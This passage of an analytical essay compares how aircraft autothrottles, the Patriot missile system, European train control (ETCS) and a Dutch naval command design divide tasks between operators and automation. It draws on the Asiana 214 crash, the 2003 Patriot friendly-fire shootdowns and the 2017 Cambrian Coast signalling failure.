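The Board, which can recommend changes but not order them, wrote to the FAA in NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to ask for better 777 training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection. It also asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed and for design requirements for a new low-energy alert. The existing alert was meant for cruise, when a pilot has height to spare. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the main report on the crash, explains that an alert for landing may need to account for height and the time engines take to respond.

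The NTSB's letter to Asiana, *Safety Recommendation* (2014), recommended changes to procedure. It called on the airline to reinforce callouts of mode selections, allow more manual flying, and tell pilots to turn off both flight directors on a visual approach when they were not following them. The last change would turn an accidental way out of HOLD into a deliberate one, but a pilot would still have to remember the second switch.

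US certification rules already required new designs to display the current mode, any armed modes and the transitions between them, and to minimise confusion about how the system behaves. The 777 had entered service in 1995, before those requirements took effect. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016) gives manufacturers an acceptable way to comply. The 2016 revision mainly changed terminology, such as replacing "pilot-not-flying" with "pilot monitoring".

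The flight director on the 777 and 787 could also surprise pilots by latching into altitude hold on the ground instead of its takeoff mode. Boeing warned operators about this in March 2022, and the FAA then issued a bulletin. The manuals described the separate behaviours but not this combination, and the FAA acknowledged that some pilots might not know of it. It advised them to follow existing procedures and keep watching the annunciator. That helps pilots who know which mode should be displayed, but the Asiana crew's annunciator showed the correct mode and they did not know what it implied.

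A 2024 FAA directive went further and required new software on several 777 models. The reasons included a finding that the 777 fleet had insufficient low-speed protection, which is close to what Asiana had argued ten years before. They also included a go-around in which the autothrottle failed to disconnect when the pilot pushed the levers forward. The autothrottle was still controlling thrust after the pilot had tried to take over, and this caused low speed.

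## The Patriot missile system: two switches that together meant fire

In Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, two levels of command shared the controls that determined whether an interceptor launched. A battery's crew runs the radar and launchers from a control station, while a battalion command post directs the batteries under it. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an order from a battalion command post caused a battery to shoot down a US Navy F-18. The person who gave the order apparently did not intend for anyone to fire.

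John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and, after the shootdown, led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains how the Army came to rely on the system's automation and why the order had the effect it did.

### Consent in one mode, a veto in the other

Patriot's computer classifies each object that the radar detects, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode (level 6) it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, an operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

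An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles. Once a person gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran the whole battle, which was reasonable at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

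That changed with the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step of an engagement, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Critics disputed how well this had worked, but the Army came away confident. By 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Meanwhile, a series of tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified objects. Operators' training never included this information, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007).

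Hawley's main complaint about the design is that automatic mode was "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". It had few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence the computer's engagement decisions while leaving the rest of the work automated. The batteries in 2003 did have an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, so the choice was not quite all or nothing. But a setting that depends on target type protects friendly aircraft only if the computer can tell them from missiles.

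### An improvised second check

The first friendly aircraft shot down by Patriot in 2003 was a British Tornado. A battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait hit it on 22 March, the official date, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and traced the mistake to a failed transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft as friendly.

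Two days later, a battery locked its radar on a US Air Force F-16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The F-16 attacked the battery and knocked out its radar, but nobody was hurt.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before the system engaged anything. The sequence on 2 April then ran as follows:

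1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track on the radar, and the system reported it as a ballistic missile. Two batteries told the command post that an Iraqi missile was coming.
2. The tactical director at the command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
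4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the predicted position of its target. There was no missile there, but the seeker found the F-18, which Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. White was killed.

According to Hawley, the tactical director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or did not remember what this implied. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary, in which the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered the battery "to launch status". This could mean that the order was intended to make the battery fire, or it may only describe the order's effect. Hawley's version is probably the better guide to the intention, because his team studied the inquiry's documents and interviewed people who knew the system, but the public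 evidence is not conclusive.

### What "ready" meant

Whether Patriot would fire depended on two settings, the battery's engagement mode and the status of its launchers. The table shows what each combination meant for a track that the computer had classified as a ballistic missile.

| Engagement mode | Launchers | What happens | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No launch until the launchers are ready and an operator approves | Battery operator |
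| Semi-automatic | Ready | Launch if an operator approves | Battery operator |
| Automatic | Standby | No launch until a launcher is ready | Whoever orders the launchers to ready |
| Automatic | Ready | Launch unless someone stops it | Computer, subject to a veto |

Because the batteries were in automatic mode, "Bring your launchers to ready" was an order to fire, rather than the order to prepare that it would have been in semi-automatic mode.

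The standby measure had implicitly changed the allocation. Automatic mode normally gives people a veto, but with the launchers on standby, nothing could fire until a person acted, so the command post now held a power of consent. This was formally stricter human control, but the tactical director gave consent in words that sounded like preparation. Whether those words led to firing depended on the battery's mode, which was set at another level of command.

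Hawley describes no display at the command post that showed the two settings together. The word HOLD was similarly ambiguous for the Asiana crew, but those pilots could at least see the autopilot's state from their seats. A tactical director who was unsure of a battery's mode would have had to ask while a missile appeared to be approaching.

Writing out the four combinations when commanders introduced the standby measure would probably have exposed the problem. They could then have required batteries to switch to semi-automatic mode before readying their launchers, or to answer the order with a warning that it would cause a launch. Either step would have taken time, and crews have little time to respond to a real missile.

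### The inquiry and the charge of hindsight

The Army's board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence after the launch to terminate the engagement, and it recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. He argues that the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged, and probably did not know that they had engaged an aircraft.

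The board had a point in principle, since a veto over an automatic mode only helps if someone is ready to use it. But someone who doesn't realise that an order will launch missiles won't be preparing to stop them. The board's report is classified, so outsiders can't judge how clear the evidence was. Hawley also had a stake in the argument, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. One of the inquiry's technical specialists later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. Still, a warning that old suggests that the causes went well beyond one person's lapse.

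As well as faulting the tactical director, the board criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and it called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. Hawley agreed with these findings. The reprimand may never have happened. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted.

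That statement came more than 20 months after the shootdown, when Central Command released its summary, which did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the aircraft. The public still cannot use whatever Patriot recorded to check who held the decision to fire.

### Who could fire afterwards

The quickest change was to take the decision to fire away from Patriot crews. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley considers that this took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one. The Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017.

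The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, giving operators more control over engagements. It also called the system's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success", SpaceNews reported. Of the eleven engagements by US batteries, nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft.

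The Army added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the Army's most important change was accepting that the system could be wrong. But training wasn't much longer than before, and crews still moved on before they had mastered the job. In tests of later software, errors like those of 2003 recurred, especially when events departed from the script.

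### The Navy's Aegis

The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how organisations can use similar technology in different ways. Both systems can alert an operator to a threat and wait for the operator to engage it manually, and both can fire unless someone intervenes. Naval command systems with finer settings also have this arrangement.

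The Army preferred the automatic mode and trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying each contact, even when Aegis could do it automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty.

Kahn and colleagues treat this mainly as a difference in doctrine and training, but their comparison also shows a difference in design. Aegis operators can separately switch on automatic queries to aircraft within a chosen area, automatic identification, and the removal of likely false tracks. Patriot's equivalent is a single automatic identification mode. Both 2003 shootdowns began with a wrong identification, so more settings at that stage might have given operators some of the influence that Hawley found missing.

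Leaving more to people has its own risks. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The accidents are too few, and their circumstances too different, to establish which service's approach is safer.

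### Did adjustability make Patriot safer?

Commanders adjusted Patriot during the war without waiting for new software, which seems a clear advantage. We can test this by considering what the false track would have caused under other settings.

If the launchers had been ready all along, with the battery in automatic mode, Patriot would have fired unless someone stopped it. The danger therefore existed without the standby measure, which gave the command post a chance to check the track. The command post did not use that chance. If the launchers had stayed on standby, White would have survived, but if the track had been a real missile, it would have got through.

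Semi-automatic mode would have required an operator at the battery to approve the shot, but this might not have saved the F-18 either. Kahn and colleagues state that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrongly identified target. If Hawley is right about the batteries' mode, this did not happen with the F-18, though it could have happened with the Tornado. Hawley also doubts that approval from a badly trained crew means much. In his view, such a crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one in practice.

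The standby measure probably reduced the risk of an accidental launch, because a false track could no longer cause one without a human order. No public figures show how many such launches it prevented. But cancelling standby was the same act as firing, so the measure protected aircraft only while the person giving the order knew the battery's mode.

### What US rules require of the interface

US policy now addresses part of this problem. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons and requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, "such as by clearly indicating" which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Scharre (2023),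 in *NOTEWORTHY*, reprints the directive with comments.

The words "such as" mean that the rule gives the division of actions only as an example of an understandable interface. The rule would still have been useful in 2003 if designers had applied it to the command post as well as the battery. A display at the command post would then have had to show that the next launcher to become ready would fire. If designers had applied the rule to each station separately, the battery could have shown its mode correctly while the tactical director remained unaware of it.

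The wording may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Secretary of Defense in a letter how the new version would prevent friendly fire. No revised text appears to be public yet.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would require weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository for failures and near misses. The target selection records could show why a computer classified interference as a ballistic missile. To explain why a launcher then fired, an investigator would also need the battery's mode, the launcher's status, and the time and wording of the order.

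## European train control: each mode assigns responsibility and every record carries the mode

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is in one mode at a time, and its rules define the driver's responsibilities in each. Patriot's commanders, by contrast, had to combine two settings to work out who would decide to fire. Every message ETCS sends to its recorder also includes the current mode.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows drivers how fast and how far they may go, and brakes the train if they exceed those limits. It is part of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), and on some lines it replaces lineside signals. A control-centre computer called the Radio Block Centre sends each train a movement authority (permission to travel along a specified part of the railway) and the speed limits for that part. The train fixes its position using balises, which are transponders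 between the rails. The Rail Delivery Group, which represents British train companies, lists the main equipment on board as a computer, a driver's screen, a data radio and a juridical recording unit, which stores evidence for use after an incident.

An ETCS level describes how the track and the train communicate, not the degree of automation. At level 2, for example, the train receives movement authorities by radio.

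### Full Supervision and Staff Responsible

A train runs in Full Supervision when it has all the train and track data needed for complete supervision, according to the European Transport Workers' Federation's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019). The driver still controls the power and brakes, but the equipment stores every limit ahead and enforces it.

In Staff Responsible, the driver moves the train under their own responsibility. *Staff responsible (SR)*, a page of the drivers' handbook from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), describes this mode in detail. ERA first issued the handbook in 2020 because Europe had no common manual for ETCS, and updated it in 2025. The table compares the two modes, task by task, on a line without lineside signals.

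| Task | Full Supervision | Staff Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Control power and brakes | Driver | Driver |
| Check that the track is clear and the points are set | Signalling system | Driver |
| Keep to the speed limits along the route | Driver, with the equipment enforcing each limit | Driver, with the equipment enforcing a single ceiling |
| Stop in the right place | Driver, with the equipment enforcing the end of the movement authority | Driver, with the equipment enforcing a set distance |

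In Staff Responsible, the driver normally has to run on sight, which means slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle visible on the line. The equipment checks the speed ceiling and the distance, and that the train doesn't run backwards, but it cannot detect whether the driver has looked at the points.

Two other modes, Stand-By and Trip, give the driver no responsibility for the train's movement. The equipment starts up in Stand-By. ERA's *Trip / Post Trip (TR)* describes Trip as the response to a dangerous event, such as passing the end of a movement authority. A reviewer can therefore look up the mode to learn what the driver was supposed to be doing, whereas the word HOLD on the Asiana crew's display did not make the pilots' task clear.

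### How a driver accepts responsibility

At the start of a journey, the driver enters an identity number and the train's details, then presses "Start". At level 2, the equipment requests a movement authority from the Radio Block Centre, and the reply determines the next mode. ERA's *Stand-By (SB)* explains that a train cleared for Full Supervision enters that mode without further action by the driver. If the reply is for Staff Responsible, the driver must first acknowledge the change.

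On a line without lineside signals, entry to Staff Responsible takes four steps:

1. The signaller gives the driver permission through a standard order called European Instruction 7.
2. The Staff Responsible symbol appears on the screen with a flashing frame.
3. The driver holds the acknowledgement button for two seconds. A shorter press has no effect.
4. The equipment changes mode and shows the steady symbol for Staff Responsible.

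On a line with lineside signals, the driver does not need Instruction 7, but must have authorisation to move and must check the speed limit before acknowledging.

The same principle covers other modes with less than full protection. In Limited Supervision, for instance, the equipment supervises the train in the background. ERA's *Limited Supervision (LS)* states that only the trackside can order this mode, but the driver still has to acknowledge it.

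Requiring an acknowledgement only when the driver takes on more of the work seems sensible. A driver who misses the start of Full Supervision will probably be more careful than necessary, whereas one who misses the start of Staff Responsible may expect the equipment to enforce limits that it does not have. On Asiana 214, nobody had to confirm that a pilot had taken over control of the airspeed.

A button press does not show that the signaller gave permission, because Instruction 7 passes between two people. It also does not prove that the driver thought about what the mode involves, since people can learn to press a flashing button out of habit.

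### Changing the limits and leaving the mode

The speed limit and the distance start at national default values. The driver may change either, but only in Staff Responsible mode and with the train at a standstill. If the train moves while the driver is typing, the equipment applies the brakes. A speed limit entered by the driver takes precedence over the national one.

ERA makes the driver responsible for entering reasonable values. If a value fails the equipment's range check, the driver can still enter it by holding the "Yes" button for two seconds. These limits can therefore catch a lapse of attention if the driver has set them sensibly, but they are weak protection against bad judgement.

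The driver can also extend the run without typing a new distance. The override function, which lets a train pass the end of its authority, restarts the supervised distance from zero. At level 2, the driver can instead request a new distance from the Radio Block Centre.

In Staff Responsible mode, the mode symbol remains visible, but the driver has to touch part of the screen to see the permitted speed and the remaining distance. The allocation is therefore inspectable, although part of it is shown only on request.

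ERA lists these ways out of Staff Responsible:

| Next mode | What starts the change |
|---|---|
| Full Supervision, Limited Supervision or On Sight | An order from the trackside |
| Shunting | The driver or an order from the trackside |
| Non-Leading or Supervised Manoeuvre | The driver |
| Unfitted or National System | Usually an order from the trackside; sometimes the driver, by changing the ETCS level |
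| Trip | The front of the train passes the distance limit while override is off, or the trackside orders a trip |
| Stand-By | The driver closes the desk; in the newest version, some changes to the train's make-up also do this |
| No Power | Someone switches the equipment off |
| Isolation | The driver isolates the equipment |
| System Failure | A fault |

Drivers can isolate the equipment, but they cannot put the train into Full Supervision. That change has to come from the trackside, which supplies the data the mode needs.

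After a trip, ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)* requires the signaller to decide whether the train can move and whether it needs special instructions, to revoke any emergency stop order, and then to authorise the driver to restart. The driver's screen shows the reason for the trip, for example "SR distance exceeded".

### What the recorder receives

*FIS Juridical Recording* (ERA, UNISIG and EEIG ERTMS Users Group, 2023), better known as SUBSET-027, version 4.0.0, specifies which events the on-board equipment must report to the recorder and what each message must contain. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, the recorder stores speeds and control actions, but SUBSET-027 also covers much of what the driver's screen showed.

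Each message begins with the same header. Apart from the message's own number and length, the header contains:

- the date and the time, in steps of 50 milliseconds;
- the train's position, measured from a balise group, with a margin of doubt on either side;
- the speed;
- the driver's identity, as entered;
- the identity of the on-board equipment and the system version it is running;
- the ETCS level and the mode.

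The equipment sends a message containing only this header every five seconds, and again whenever the mode, the level or the system version changes. Message 11 adds what the driver did on the screen, such as acknowledging Staff Responsible or selecting override. Message 21 adds one bit for each of about a hundred symbols, set to 1 if the symbol was showing. Message 25 adds the speed and distance the driver entered for Staff Responsible.

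ETCS headers record the current mode but not the previous one, unlike the log for the leaking pipe. They repeat the mode so often that if the message recording a change were lost, the next message would soon show the new mode. A gap of more than five seconds would also indicate that messages were missing.

However, the header has no field for who started a change or why, so a reviewer has to infer this from neighbouring messages, such as one recording a driver's action or an order from the Radio Block Centre.

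### Reading a record line by line

The following record is invented. Driver D417 starts a journey at level 2 on a line without lineside signals, enters Staff Responsible, sets a distance limit of 500 metres and runs past it. The record leaves out the five-second messages and any warnings before the limit. Positions are in metres from where the train was standing, and speeds are in km/h.

| Time | Mode | Position | Speed | Message | What a reviewer could conclude |
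|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:14:02 | Stand-By | 0 | 0 | 11: "Start" selected | The driver asked to begin and was not yet responsible for moving the train |
| 06:14:09 | Stand-By | 0 | 0 | 9: Radio Block Centre authorises Staff Responsible | The control centre's computer did not offer Full Supervision |
| 06:14:10 | Stand-By | 0 | 0 | 21: acknowledgement symbol appears | The request was on the screen |
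| 06:14:31 | Stand-By | 0 | 0 | 11: Staff Responsible acknowledged | Someone held the button for two seconds, 21 seconds after the request |
| 06:14:31 | Staff Responsible | 0 | 0 | 1: header only | The driver was responsible for the movement from this moment |
| 06:15:20 | Staff Responsible | 0 | 0 | 25: distance 500 m, speed 30 km/h | The limits in force were the driver's, not the national defaults |
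| 06:17:48 | Trip | 501 | 14 | 1: header only | The driver's responsibility for the movement ended here |
| 06:17:48 | Trip | 501 | 14 | 3: emergency brake commanded | The equipment ordered the stop |
| 06:17:48 | Trip | 501 | 14 | 23: "SR distance exceeded" appears | The trip was for passing the distance limit, not for an emergency stop order |

The reviewer can combine the lines to establish who held which task throughout. The driver set a limit, and 148 seconds later the train passed it at less than half the permitted speed. Any request for the equipment to show or hide the limits is also recorded. This record contains none, so the driver was probably running without the remaining distance on the screen.

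The reviewer can't tell from the record whether the driver wanted 500 metres or meant to type 1,500. SUBSET-027 has no message for Instruction 7, so the reviewer would need the control centre's voice recordings or written orders to find out whether the signaller gave permission. D417 is only the number that someone typed at the start of the journey.

### The Cambrian Coast failure

A record of this kind can show which limits the equipment was enforcing, but not whether they were the right ones. On 20 October 2017, the equipment was enforcing the wrong limits on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, part of a pilot ERTMS installation in operation since 2011. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains what went wrong.

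Seven temporary speed restrictions applied to the line, all near level crossings, to give people time to see a train coming. Conventional lines mark such restrictions with trackside signs. The Cambrian lines had no such signs because the restrictions were supposed to appear on the driver's screen with the other speed limits, and the equipment would then enforce them.

Signallers at the Machynlleth control centre typed restrictions into a terminal. A server called GEST passed them to the Radio Block Centre, which included them in movement authorities. The Radio Block Centre kept the restrictions in volatile memory, which a restart erases, so GEST had to send them again each time.

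1. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the Radio Block Centre restarted itself. A train had asked for part of a movement authority that it had already given up to another train, and the software treated a restart as the safe response. This kind of restart occurred 10 to 12 times a year.
2. GEST did not resend the restrictions, but the signallers' screen showed all seven with green flags, which meant that they were loaded.
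3. At about 23:19 the signallers allowed normal running to resume.
4. The next morning, three trains passed over the affected line. None of their drivers reported a problem.
5. At about 10:02 a fourth train, on its way to Pwllheli, ran through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Afterwards, the driver reported a fault with the information on the screen.
6. A technician looking into the report discovered that no temporary restrictions were reaching any train.

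There was no accident. While staff tried to fix the fault, signallers and drivers kept trains moving with spoken and written instructions. Normal operation resumed at 15:50.

The rules require drivers to learn the current restrictions from a weekly notice and to report any that are missing from the screen. This restriction had been in place since 2014, so regular drivers on the line would have known it. RAIB observed that drivers rely heavily on the speed shown by ERTMS, which may override what they remember from the notice. The human back-up worked only with the fourth driver, after the train had passed through the restriction.

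### One fault behind the upload and the check

RAIB traced the failure to one part of the GEST software, the Operation thread. This thread sent the restrictions to the Radio Block Centre, processed the reports that came back, and passed them to the signallers' screen. When the thread stopped, it no longer sent restrictions or processed reports, so the screen kept showing what it had received before the restart.

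The designers had known that GEST alone was not reliable enough. Railway standards rank safety functions from level 1 to level 4, and ETCS must enforce speed limits at level 4, which means less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. GEST met only level 2. To make up the difference, the supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), relied on signallers, who had to compare the screen with a printed list of restrictions after each restart before unlocking the Radio Block Centre.

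A check like this helps only if it still works when the thing it checks has failed. If the upload fails with probability p and the check misses a failed upload with probability q, the probability of an undetected failure is p × q. But if the fault that stops the upload also freezes the screen, q is 1 for that fault, and the signallers' check adds no protection however careful they are. The same fault also defeated the software's automatic check, which should have kept the unlock button disabled.

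An "unknown exception" message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. The fault also changed how the flags returned after a restart. Normally they turn red, disappear and return one by one in green, but with this fault they all return at once. Nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this difference.

None of the written requirements specified a separate path from the Radio Block Centre to the screen. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and colleagues in Spain wrote the software, so an unwritten assumption could easily get lost.

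The ERTMS design for a French high-speed line had the same arrangement at first. Before that system went into service, Ansaldo moved its restrictions into memory that survives a restart, mainly to remove the need for a human check. The company could have made the same change to the Cambrian system, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

### What investigators could and could not reconstruct

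RAIB could establish the sequence of events, the speeds and the absence of the restrictions from evidence that included the train recorders and a maintenance log from the control centre. The log showed that the restrictions had loaded correctly after the previous restart, on 27 September, so the problem arose after that.

The reason the Operation thread stopped is less certain. RAIB thinks a corrupted database was probably responsible, but the staff restoring the service had deleted the database, and the server's event log had been overwritten. The staff had no instructions about what to save, and kept the data that had been useful in the past.

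To fill the gap, Hitachi built a replica of the system in France and reverse-engineered the software. Engineers could reproduce the failure by stopping the thread, which they could do by corrupting the identity of a restriction in the database. No other fault they tested matched all the evidence. This is a strong case, but the deleted files could have shown directly what caused the failure. They might also have shown whether a person, a software error or a failing disk had corrupted the data.

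A reviewer could not have found the missing restrictions from the train recorders alone. If the train was in Full Supervision, the normal mode for such a line, its record would have shown that mode, a permitted speed and the driver obeying it. The reviewer would also have needed the list of restrictions that should have applied that day, just as the investigator of the leaking pipe needed a dated copy of the policy.

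### A display of what is in force

The driver's screen showed the limits that the equipment was enforcing, so a driver who knew about the restriction could see that it was missing. The signallers' screen still showed the limits enforced before the restart, and because these matched the printed list, the signallers had no reason to suspect a problem.

A display of the allocation therefore has to be derived from the state in force, not from the last command or an earlier report. GEST's designers intended it to show what the Radio Block Centre held, but it had no way to reveal that the reports had stopped. The half-second tests of the links on either side of the Operation thread could only show that the links worked. If the flags had turned grey whenever a fresh report failed to arrive, the signallers would have known that the screen was out of date.

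The high-speed line HS1, which runs from London to the Channel Tunnel, handles restarts differently. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), includes HS1's account. When HS1's control system restarts, it reads the restrictions back from the interlocking, the equipment that holds them and applies them to trains. If an interlocking restarts, it automatically applies all its remote protections. Losing data should therefore stop or slow trains instead of letting them run too fast.

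After the Cambrian failure, staff at Machynlleth began making independent checks of restrictions. At first, after a restart, they entered every restriction by hand and sent a test train to confirm it. Later they used the maintenance log to verify what the Radio Block Centre had received, and maintenance staff checked every day that the restrictions were being sent to trains.

### The recommendations and their status

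RAIB made five recommendations, and all are now closed. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023) listed three as closed in June 2023, and ORR closed the other two in March 2024.

| Recommendation | For | Closed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set out the customer's role in checking safety-critical software | Network Rail, the track owner | June 2023 |
| 2. Review how the company designs and validates such software | Hitachi STS | June 2023 |
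| 3. Collect and share lessons from software failures | Network Rail | March 2024 |
| 4. Save the data needed to investigate failures on the Cambrian lines | Network Rail, with Hitachi STS | June 2023 |
| 5. Ensure that restrictions are correct after a restart | Hitachi STS | March 2024 |

For the third recommendation, the industry created a library of case studies, mostly from outside the railways. For the fifth, Hitachi added memory to the Cambrian Radio Block Centre so that it keeps the restrictions through a restart, and Network Rail has used the new memory since May 2022. Tests showed that the 2017 failure could no longer occur. Stewart notes that testing cannot fully guarantee how software will behave, so the safety case relies mainly on compliance with development standards. The explanation for closing the recommendation describes the new memory but doesn't mention a separate data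 path for the signallers' screen.

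## Naval command: levels of automation set for each task and each contact

The crew of a warship's command centre may be following dozens of aircraft and vessels, known as contacts, at once, and may want the computer's help with only some of them. Between 2007 and 2010, Tjerk de Greef, Henryk Arciszewski and Jan van Delft of TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, developed a design in which each contact can have its own division of work between crew and computer, whereas a train is in one ETCS mode at a time and that mode covers everything the driver does. They tested the design in simulation with people from the Royal Netherlands Navy.

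The design is for a combat management system, the software that combines a ship's sensor readings and supports the crew's decisions. For each contact, the system keeps a track, a file with its position, speed, type and identity. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (2009), de Greef and Arciszewski describe the crew's tasks for each track. Classification establishes the type of aircraft or vessel, and identification establishes whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. Threat assessment judges the danger it poses, and engagement covers deciding to use force and carrying out that decision. The crew also has to keep watching every contact, because a neutral aircraft can leave its air lane and dive.

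### Dividing contacts as well as tasks

The crew identifies each contact separately, and an airliner on a regular route is much easier to identify than a small boat that has just turned towards the ship. This makes it hard to assign identification as a whole to either a person or a machine. The Dutch design therefore divides the work by contact as well as by task. The machine might identify the airliners while the operator identifies the boat. The operator gets more help when some contacts are moved to the machine and less when they are moved back.

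For the leaking pipe, a function h(m, k) gave the holder of task k in mode m. Here, each combination of contact c and task k has its own level, L(c, k), instead of a single mode, and that level determines whose view counts. The table shows the four levels for an invented case in which the operator has marked a contact neutral but the machine's calculations classify it as suspect.

| Level | Whose view counts | What the operator gets | The contact marked neutral |
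|---|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | Operator's | The machine's view, on request | Stays neutral, and nothing draws attention to it |
| CONSENT | Operator's | A signal when the two views differ | Stays neutral, with a signal to look again |
| VETO | Machine's | An alert about what the machine is doing, and a chance to intervene | Becomes suspect unless the operator intervenes |
| SYSTEM | Machine's | No alert | Becomes suspect |

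At CONSENT, the machine only points out a disagreement, whereas in the cooling plant's Consent mode it needed the operator's permission to act. VETO does not specify whether the alert comes before or after the action. An operator can correct a wrong identity either way, but a veto on an engagement is useful only if the alert comes first.

*Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, 2009) describes a machine that may change the level of automation by itself, but only within upper and lower bounds that the user sets beforehand in "working agreements". The bounds are meant to stop the machine from taking over responsibility that nobody intended to give it.

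With 34 contacts and three tasks, 102 levels are in force at any moment, too many for any operator to read as a list. To make the allocation inspectable, a designer would probably have to show the levels for the contact the operator selects, and mark on the main display which contacts are assigned to the machine.

### Two stored views of every contact

The machine works continuously on every contact, including those the operator is handling, and the system stores the machine's calculated results separately from the data the operator enters. De Greef and Arciszewski call these two sets of data "world views".

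Changing a level is easy under this arrangement because the machine has already stored its own identity for each contact. When a contact moves from CONSENT to VETO, the only change is that the ship starts to act on the machine's identity for it instead of the operator's.

*A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (De Greef and Arciszewski, 2007) describes a system that signals the operator only when new evidence has changed the machine's assessment and the new assessment differs from the operator's. If the operator has already marked a contact hostile, no signal appears when the machine also classifies it as hostile. The operator responds to a signal by entering an assessment. The system stores it and measures how long the response took.

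The following log for one contact is invented. It concerns identification only.

| Time | Operator's view | Machine's view | Level | Identity in force | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Pending | Pending | CONSENT | Pending | Contact appears |
| 14:02:41 | Neutral | Neutral | CONSENT | Neutral | Operator identifies it |
| 14:09:15 | Neutral | Suspect | CONSENT | Neutral | Contact leaves its air lane; signal appears |
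| 14:10:05 | Neutral | Suspect | VETO | Suspect | Contact crosses a critical range; machine raises the level |
| 14:10:20 | Suspect | Suspect | VETO | Suspect | Operator agrees |

A reviewer can see that the ship treated a contact as neutral for 50 seconds after the machine had classified it as suspect, and that the operator had received a signal and not answered it. If the system had kept only one identity for each contact, the log would show only a change from neutral to suspect at 14:10:05. The reviewer could not tell whether the machine had detected the change of course earlier, or whether the operator had disagreed with the machine or hadn't looked.

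On the USS Vincennes, the crew's report of the Iranian airliner contradicted Aegis's correct identification in this way. Comparing the two stored views would have drawn attention to the mismatch, though a crew might have ignored it during a gunfight.

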